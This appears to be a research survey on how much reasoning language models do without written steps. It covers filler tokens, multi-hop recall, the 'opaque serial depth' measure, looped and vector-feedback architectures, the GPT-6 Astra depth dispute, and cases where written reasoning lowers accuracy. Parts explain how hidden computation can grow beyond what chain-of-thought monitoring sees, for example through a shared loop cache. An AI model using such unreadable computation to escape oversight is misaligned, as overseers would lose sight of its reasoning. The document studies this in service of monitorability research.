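In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task called 3SUM that suits this kind of work. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. A list of 12 strings contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. Each filler dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check all the pairs at once for a matching third string.

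A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters solved 3SUM perfectly on lists of 12 when a row of dots came before its answer. Without the dots it reached 66%, which was close to guessing, even though it had trained for five times as long. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without the dots.

The network learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples spelled out the pair sums, in a form where no sum depended on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, the dots gave no benefit. When they used a more natural chain of thought, in which later steps depended on earlier results, what the network learned failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. Most reasoning in ordinary text is of that dependent kind, so it was unclear whether a general language model would ever learn to use the dots.

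Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs far more dots than written steps to compute parity. Writing the running parities of n bits takes only n tokens, but a trace of dots must be longer than any fixed power of n, though an exponentially long one is enough. This is because a hard-attention transformer that writes only dots is equivalent to a shallow circuit without majority gates, and such circuits must be enormous to compute parity. The theorem does not cover softmax attention, but in training experiments, dots did not extend the lengths at which softmax transformers learned parity either.

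### Filler in large language models

Early tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler. According to Pfau and colleagues, two studies from 2023 found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with filler as when they answered directly.

In December 2025 Greenblatt reported a different result for newer models. Each prompt contained ten example problems with answers but no working, then the problem to solve, then the numbers from 1 to 300, and the model had to give its answer immediately. Adding the numbers raised Opus 4.5's score on the 907 competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers, as did giving the problem five times. Repetition has an extra advantage because the model can use the complete problem when it processes each word of the second copy, whereas in the first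 copy it can use only the words up to that point.

Changing a prompt can alter a model's score for many reasons, so Greenblatt also tested the filler and the sentence explaining it separately. With the explanation but no filler, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as before. It scored 50.4% with the filler alone, so the improvement came from the filler tokens themselves.

The gain was larger on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, where adding 100 filler numbers raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%. Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic, since the competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic. Very long filler often lowered scores again, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did not improve. For models that benefited from having the problem repeated, the gain was equivalent to a time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

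Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models in 2026 with filler that counted from 1 to 100. Some of their results, in percent correct without and with filler, were:

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
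| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on these tasks, so the results can't show how much filler helps the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, but the model had to write the filler itself, and the researchers warn that this may have skewed which answers they counted.

The type of filler mattered too. The types that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no examples helped it most when the prompt had ten. Lists of animals or colours cut the larger Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, because it wrote long answers instead of short ones. In one setting, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from accessing the question. The model could not have used those positions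 to work on the problem, so a higher score does not by itself prove that a model used filler for extra computation.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides more direct evidence from two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

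The researchers then applied the model's last step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to vectors from earlier layers. This technique, the logit lens, gives a rough reading of what a vector represents. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum was missing.

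To check that the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues replaced what attention had stored at the filler positions with the data from a question about a different fact. The model then gave the other question's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer became much more likely in the rest. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered without filler, but they were spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison fits the theory that filler widens a single pass, but it covers only one model and one task.

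### Chaining facts from memory

Suppose a model must name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. It has to recall the age, 86, and then the element, radon. Researchers call each recall a hop. If the model can't write "86", it has to find the number in an early enough layer that later layers can look up the element.

Models often fail at this even when they know both facts. According to a review of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a network may retrieve the linking fact correctly but not use it in its higher layers. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which copying vectors from a late layer into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing down the linking fact has a similar effect because it sends the fact back to the first layer.

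A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can guess the answer without knowing the year. They therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

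In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by training models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure may therefore reflect how models store recently taught facts more than how many hops they can make.

Greenblatt (2026) built the questions for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* from real facts with little obvious connection. They were chosen so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The filler was again a count to 300.

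| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance at four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that unseen reasoning inflated its scores.

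In the same experiments, accuracy fell sharply when a question required an extra serial step. A model can recall two numbers at the same time when asked for their sum, such as uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of such sums right and Opus 4.5 got 86%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Gemini's score fell to 36% and Opus 4.5's to 7%, even though looking up an element by its number is easy on its own.

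Models combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved. In another test, the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and irrelevant chains mixed in. The models then correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two did no better than chance.

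That advantage depends on the form of the problem. When the same models had to navigate an artificial network of linked points, they identified a direct neighbour 99 to 100% of the time but a point two links away only 9 to 40% of the time. Another 12 models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Smaller models can fail at even simpler chains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt lists three people's birth years and states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of the other people. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. Only the transformers reached about 50%, and only when the prompt contained no unrelated text. The researchers expect larger models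 with more training data to do better, but think that three hops would need even larger training runs.

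## What is lost when every thought must pass through text?

A model that recalls a linking fact in too late a layer to use it can write the fact down and start again from the first layer. But the token it writes carries very little of what the network had computed by then.

### Seventeen bits per token

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information, because 2^17 = 131,072. The model uses its final layer's output vector to choose the token. If that vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, it nominally holds 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as many as the token.

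Both figures are upper limits. A network can't use every bit of a vector independently, since many entries vary together and the last digits are mostly noise. A predictable token also conveys far less than 17 bits. If the model gave a token a 90% chance, choosing it conveys only about 0.15 bits.

Each layer stores its keys and values in a cache, so later tokens can attend to computation that was never written as text. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a stored result can be read only by layers above the one that produced it, and that the top layer's output never enters the cache. To use a stored result in its early layers, the model has to write it as a token or recompute it at a new position.

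The same restriction lets developers train on every position of a text at once, but Wang and colleagues note that it has no such advantage when the model generates text one token at a time.

### Opaque serial depth

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much hidden step-by-step computation a model's architecture allows. This measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation that does not pass through an interpretable intermediate step. Counting layers would be simpler, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer, and some kinds of layer involve longer calculations than others.

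They therefore treat the network as a circuit. Each gate performs one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the gates can add pairs at the same time, then add pairs of those sums. The depth of this circuit therefore grows slowly as the text gets longer, whereas the circuits in the TC0 proofs had constant depth because their gates could take any number of inputs.

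A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the researchers calculate an upper bound on this depth from a circuit they can construct.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

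| Part of the network | Multiplication | Addition | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. Each unit in the second layer adds four products in two steps, first adding them in pairs and then adding the two results. The four units work at the same time, so a wider layer adds little depth. With eight units in each hidden layer, each of these sums would take only one more step.

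In a language model, the prompt and the written tokens count as interpretable, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on its length is 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, at the longest text each model accepts. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps.

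Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how the depth grows in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of entries in each vector, and K the number of reasoning steps the model takes without readable text. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
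| Latent reasoning | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of internal vectors | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so hidden computation can run along the whole text as well as through the layers. In latent reasoning, a model does several steps of reasoning in its internal vectors instead of in text. If it runs the full network 1,000 times before it writes anything readable, its opaque depth is 1,000 times that of one pass.

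These figures are upper bounds on the length of a hidden computation, and don't measure how well a trained model would use the available depth. They can also be higher than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically, and for Gemma 3 its results were about 28% higher than those worked out by hand.

They also applied the program to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The bound was just 4,096, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported results from the same program that don't fit that pattern, with a bound of 21,235 for a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model with 31 billion.

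### Which text counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide that. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone, or considering how the text was rewarded in training.

In September 2026, Redwood Research published a fixed rule based on how the model came to write the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, treat an output as a readable point if it meets these conditions:

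- The model first learned to produce such output by predicting material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images.
- The output contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known function.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

They add that training must not adjust the output as if it were a continuous internal vector, although this mostly follows from their other conditions.

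Under this rule, a chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Newly invented tokens with no human meaning do not count as readable, even if a model writes them one at a time like words. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training, from the planned architecture, training method and use. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

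Sheffield and colleagues also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which shortens many calculations. With such gates, their bound for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is 1,954 steps instead of 4,490. That is 73 steps for each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby tokens, 79 for each of the four layers that attend to the whole text, and 32 for choosing the next token. Figures based on the two definitions are not directly comparable.

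No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by the Redwood measure. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing at its past rate, depth will double only every three to four years.

The measure can still be misleading. A routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers accounts for 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's steps. The routine has no learned parameters and cannot do sophisticated reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their definition.

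### Continuous thoughts and loops

Some designs let a model reason for longer without producing a token. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final internal vector back into the first layer as the next input. Each step of this "continuous chain of thought" adds a full forward pass of computation that does not appear as text. A related approach feeds back an average of many tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, so the model does not have to commit to one word.

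A recurrent-depth model instead repeats some of its layers before producing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, on about 800 billion tokens. It has two initial layers, four that it can repeat, and two final ones. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose it when they run the model.

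Huginn's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 49% with the fewest loops in the comparison to 70% with the most. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, it rose from 43% to 65%. These gains probably overstate the value of looping, because the model trained with about 32 loops on average, which put it at a disadvantage with only a few. OLMo 2, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters, reached 83% on ARC-Easy, but it had trained on five times as much text.

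More loops help with some tasks more than others. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, Huginn's HellaSwag score levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming kept rising. He also describes a 2025 study in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much information a model could store.

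Newer and larger models often use only a few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and its developers found that a third round improved it too little to justify the extra computation. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka also discusses, compared looped and conventional models with the same number of parameters and about the same computation per token. The models had up to 54 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Looping the middle half of the layers twice reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by an estimated 7 to 18%.

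A looped model can still write a chain of thought. If the whole network runs k times for each token, its opaque depth is k times larger, but each written token still ends the hidden computation. That limit disappears if the model can also pass internal vectors from its late layers at one token to its early layers at the next.

### Sending vectors back along with the token

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer sends both the chosen token and the final internal vector back to the first layer. If e is the token's vector and h is the top-layer vector from the previous position, the next input is

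(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the returned vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

Training is harder because each input depends on the output at the position before it. Wang and colleagues trained normally for the first 75% of the run, then processed each text two or three times, with each pass using the previous pass's final vectors, shifted by one position. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Including three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this.

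The models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens, then fine-tuned to follow instructions. The scores below are percentages. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks, and a model gets three attempts at each task.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
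|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

Because of the repeated passes, pretraining this full-bandwidth model took as much compute as training a standard one on 600 billion tokens. That was more than the first standard model used but less than the second, and the full-bandwidth model still beat the second on three of the four tests. With the feedback switched off, it scored 68.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the first standard model, so its advantage on that test came from the returned vectors and not simply from the extra training.

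The feedback also made some answers shorter. Before instruction tuning, a model often solved MATH-500 problems with less written reasoning when it could use the returned vectors. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples came from models that wrote out every step.

Wang and colleagues correctly say that their full-bandwidth transformer does not increase the total serial depth of generation, which is the number of layers times the number of tokens with or without the feedback. But a standard transformer must pass through a readable token after every forward pass, whereas theirs can carry an internal vector along the whole chain. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give it a very high opaque depth, even though it also writes ordinary text.

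In tests on two models, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that sending back a vector from shortly before the end of the network worked better than sending back the final one. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in the other, where a block is an attention layer and its feed-forward network. They suggest that the final vector is too specialised for predicting the next token, which the model receives anyway. Their design, attention latent feedback, uses learned weights to let each part of the network draw on the previous token's outputs from the same depth and every greater depth.

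They tested it on mixture-of-experts models with up to 4 billion parameters. The largest used 162 million of these for each token and averaged 47.0% accuracy on 17 benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for the full-bandwidth design and 45.1% for a standard one. Generating text took about 1% more computation, and training took about 25% more. The smallest standard model would have needed 1.38 times as much training text to match the version with feedback. However, developers who can also enlarge the model would do about as well by spending the extra training compute on a larger standard transformer.

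Much of the improvement may come from how the model processes the prompt. When the largest model generated its own answers on 13 tasks, feedback raised its average score from 37.5% to 39.7% if it processed the prompt twice, but only to 38.0% if it processed it once. Most of these tasks have short answers, however, so the feedback had few generated tokens over which to help. At these model sizes, the narrow channel between tokens seems to reduce accuracy modestly. The effect could be larger or smaller in much larger models with long chains of thought.

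### Revising a whole block of text

Google's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, so it fills a block with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps instead of writing from left to right. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token vectors weighted by each token's latest probability. These averages can represent several possible words at once, so people can't simply read them.

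If the intermediate states count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, only 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's depth. The higher figure assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

Engels and colleagues removed most of the unreadable information to test whether the model needed it. At each step, they kept only the eight most likely tokens for each position or, in another version, only tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The tokens that passed the 3% threshold were mostly guesses at the final text for that position or a nearby one. The top eight included many arbitrary tokens, because the model often assigned nearly all the probability to one token.

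Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary model, but warn that a model with a different design or more reinforcement learning might not. Sheffield and colleagues still classify it as having high opaque depth, because their rule depends on how a model learned to use its intermediate states, not on whether researchers can later translate them. The choice between these approaches changes DiffusionGemma's score by a factor of about 26.

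### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI has not confirmed this. According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

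Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor rules out loops. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses them, but says it could instead have up to twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping, but Pachocki's published reply mentions only the overall depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* puts the number of loops at three or four, which is a guess based on the same statement.

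The comparison with GPT-4 also leaves unclear how much depth changed between Astra and the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit Pachocki's description.

Ryan Greenblatt also objected that Astra might have an adjustable number of loops, which OpenAI had set low but could easily increase. Huginn shows that such a design is possible, but later models use few loops, which suggests that adding more is not always worthwhile. Geoffrey Irving questioned whether such a limit offers much safety. Experts in circuit complexity had told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low.

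A limit on the loops per token could also fail to limit the hidden chain if the loops share a cache. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues let later loops overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room to store only five. Its sixth loop overwrites the entry from the first. In its first loop on the next token, the model reads what it computed in the sixth loop on the previous token and can continue from there. Each token then extends the hidden chain by about five loops, so 100 tokens allow a chain of about 500, whatever the tokens contain. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this design's opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

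Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra shares its cache in this way. Pachocki did not say whether his figure covered one token or a whole answer. It would rule out a hidden chain that keeps growing only if it covered a whole answer.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour is clearer. LatentMathBench, an informal test posted on an online forum in September 2026, gives a model starting values for a few variables and a long list of updates. A short version might be a = 5, b = 2, a = a + b, b = a − b, for which the final value of b is 5. The model must give the final value without writing any working. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle calculations about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could handle, and about seven times as long as those GPT-4 could.

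Some of that lead came from shortcuts, because on certain long but simple problems Astra could predict the final value statistically without following every step. To make such guesses harder, the test's creator added versions that used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Every model scored lower on these, but Astra still led the other OpenAI models by a factor of about three. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* likewise found that Astra performed much better on tasks that need serial reasoning, and put its most likely time horizon without written steps at 15 to 40 minutes.

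These results are good evidence that Astra can do more unwritten serial work than earlier OpenAI models, but they don't show how. Better training alone can have a large effect, as it did for the small transformer that learned four-digit multiplication only after practising with written steps. Even a modest increase in depth might be enough. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which open-weight models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, which is close to Astra's lead over GPT-4 on the original LatentMathBench. This estimate is rough because those models differed in other ways and repeating layers may help less than adding new ones. Even so, Astra's scores are compatible with Pachocki's statement and don't require a shared cache to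 explain them.

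## When do written steps lower accuracy?

Many questions don't need a long serial computation, and on some of them a model does better if it answers immediately. Written steps can leave out information the model had already extracted, or commit it to a mistake. If the task depends on a pattern in a set of examples, the model may also state a wrong rule and follow that instead of the pattern.

### Evidence from 2024

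*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,218 comparisons of accuracy with and without chain of thought, taken from 110 papers. Written steps raised average accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, by 12.3 in mathematics and by 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without, although many researchers at the time assumed that chain of thought helps with almost any kind of reasoning.

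"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad multi-subject exam, as much as 95% of the gain from written steps came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Outside mathematics, the paper found no feature of a question that predicted whether written steps would help.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words, and gave larger versions to language models. Written steps clearly lowered most models' accuracy on three of them: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden pattern, recognising faces, and learning labels that have exceptions. The average loss across all six tasks was larger than in any of 100,000 random samples of the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected.

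The other three tasks gave mixed results. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction, but GPT-4o's accuracy on one version of this task rose from 53% to 94% when it wrote out its steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that models benefit from the formal logic in their training text, which the people in the original experiment had not studied. Comparing models with people is therefore a good way to find tasks worth testing, but it doesn't show that models fail for the same reasons.

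### Spatial questions about images

The most detailed evidence concerns questions such as which of two objects in a picture is in front. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested 15 open and six closed vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions with two possible answers. In the direct condition, Zhang compared the probabilities that an open model gave to the two answer letters immediately after the question. In the step-by-step condition, the model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning before Zhang made the same comparison.

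On a set of 2,850 questions, written steps significantly lowered the accuracy of six out of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised one model's accuracy by 2.5 points. The length of the text was not the cause, because accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of the score for direct answers when Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length and started a new turn for the answer. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points.

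Zhang then examined 3,014 cases in which seven of these models answered correctly without writing steps but wrongly after writing them. In 57% of these cases, the last spatial relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. Most often the model misread an overlap, for example by stating that the shape in the question was on top when it was underneath.

In another 24% of losses, the model wrote a true relation but chose the wrong option. This happened mainly when the question reversed the wording. For example, a model might correctly write "F is in front of K", then answer "no" to "Is K behind F?". Models made such errors on 29.5% of reversed questions, but on only 2.4% of those that repeated the written relation. In the remaining losses, the model wrote no clear relation.

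Some of the largest drops came from a set of computer-drawn shapes in which the front shape was always larger, so a model could answer directly from size alone. Without that set, only three of the eight models lost accuracy significantly. On 767 other questions, all about photographs, no model's overall score changed significantly, because losses on some question types cancelled gains on others. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on one test of relative depth but rose by 8.6 points on questions about which object was higher.

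### Details that words leave out

A model can state a relation incorrectly even when its network contains the right information. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors at the word where a model stated the relation. In three models, the classifier identified the true depth order with 88 to 93% accuracy, even among cases where the models had written the same claim.

Writing steps also changed which visual cues the models used. Many relied on the rule that an object lower in the picture is closer, but all 13 models that Zhang tested for this relied on it less after writing steps. That helped on scenes where the rule was misleading. But some models also relied less on reliable cues, such as which outline interrupts the other where two shapes overlap.

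The overall effect mostly depends on whether the relation a model writes is more accurate than its direct answer:

accuracy with steps − direct accuracy ≈ accuracy of the written relation − direct accuracy

On the set where the front shape was always larger, Qwen3-VL-8B got 82.1% of questions right when it answered directly. When it wrote steps first, 61.5% of its written relations and 61.9% of its final answers were correct. On a different set, the written relations of a larger model, InternVL3.5-38B, were about 10 points more accurate than its direct answers, and writing steps raised its accuracy by 11.6 points. In 13 tests with photographs, the gap between the accuracy of the written relations and that of the direct answers predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average.

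Liu and colleagues' face-recognition task shows more directly how a description can lose the relevant information. The models saw one face and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces matched on seven described features, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so describing those features could not tell them apart. All six models scored lower when they wrote out steps, though one drop was not statistically significant. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, fell only from 98% to 95%.

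A model that writes steps can also describe details that the image doesn't contain. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, replaced images with plain grey ones and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% when it wrote steps. Another model, asked where a cave was relative to some trees, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image and gave coordinates for it.

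Kancheti and colleagues found that written steps lowered open models' accuracy by about three points on average across 13 spatial benchmarks with real images. The effect on OpenAI's models was much smaller. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with steps and 69.7% without, and GPT-5-mini scored about the same either way.

The newer closed models in Zhang's study didn't lose accuracy overall either. On a set of difficult overlapping shapes, asking for written steps changed their scores by between −1.6 and +1.9 points. But most of these models had already used hidden reasoning in the "direct" condition, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Zhang also compared models with hidden reasoning on and off. Turning it on made Qwen3.8-Max slightly worse at telling which shape was in front and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash slightly better.

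Reasoning training can turn the loss into a gain. Two open models trained this way, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points from written reasoning on a set where the answer could not be inferred from size or height.

### Commitment to a written claim

A false sentence would do little harm if the model checked the image again before answering. To test whether models do this, Zhang edited the first sentence in which a model said which shape was in front, then let the model continue. When the edited sentence was true, five of the six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12 points lower because it often drew the wrong conclusion from the edited wording.

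Replacing the claim with a neutral sentence didn't help, because the models then made new errors at about the same rate. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was 99.2% accurate when the first claim was true and 17.6% accurate when it was false, compared with 96.4% when it answered directly.

Zhang also kept the text and mirrored the photograph, which reverses the answer to a question about left and right. A model that looks at the image should therefore change its answer. The image effect measures how much less often a model gives the originally correct answer after the change. It is 100 if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference. Across seven open models and 151 photographs, the effect averaged 69.6 when the models answered directly and 3.4 when the prompt included the reasoning they had written for the original photograph, without its conclusion. The models corrected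 none of the 125 false relations in these texts by looking at the image.

A model that relies on its own reasoning isn't necessarily making a mistake. Some of the texts also still contained parts of a conclusion. Stricter editing raised Qwen3-VL-32B's image effect on drawn shapes from 0.1 to 24.2, still far below the 92.8 for direct answers.

Zhang gave the closed models a similar test. Each model wrote its reasoning about one image, then received a version with the front and back shapes swapped and had to reply with only a letter. The table shows the image effect for direct answers and for answers with the earlier reasoning in the prompt.

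| Model | Easier scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 → 100 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 → 100 | 93.3 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 99.3 → 4.7 | 62.0 → 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.0 → 12.8 | 14.0 → 2.7 |
| HY4 | 76.7 → 10.7 | 18.0 → 4.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image, while the other three models mostly followed their own text. However, Zhang ran those other three with reasoning switched off. Claude used hidden reasoning every time it saw a changed image, and Astra did so on 145 of the 150 difficult scenes. Gemini's output doesn't show whether it reasons. Hidden reasoning may not be necessary, since Astra used none on 59 of the easier pairs and still followed the image every time. But the test can't fully separate the effect of hidden reasoning from other differences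 between the models, because Astra itself determined when to reason.

Claude had written a false relation about 17 of the difficult scenes. Swapping the shapes made those relations true, but Claude then gave the wrong answer in at least nine cases. It seems to have noticed that the image had changed and reversed its answer without correcting the original error.

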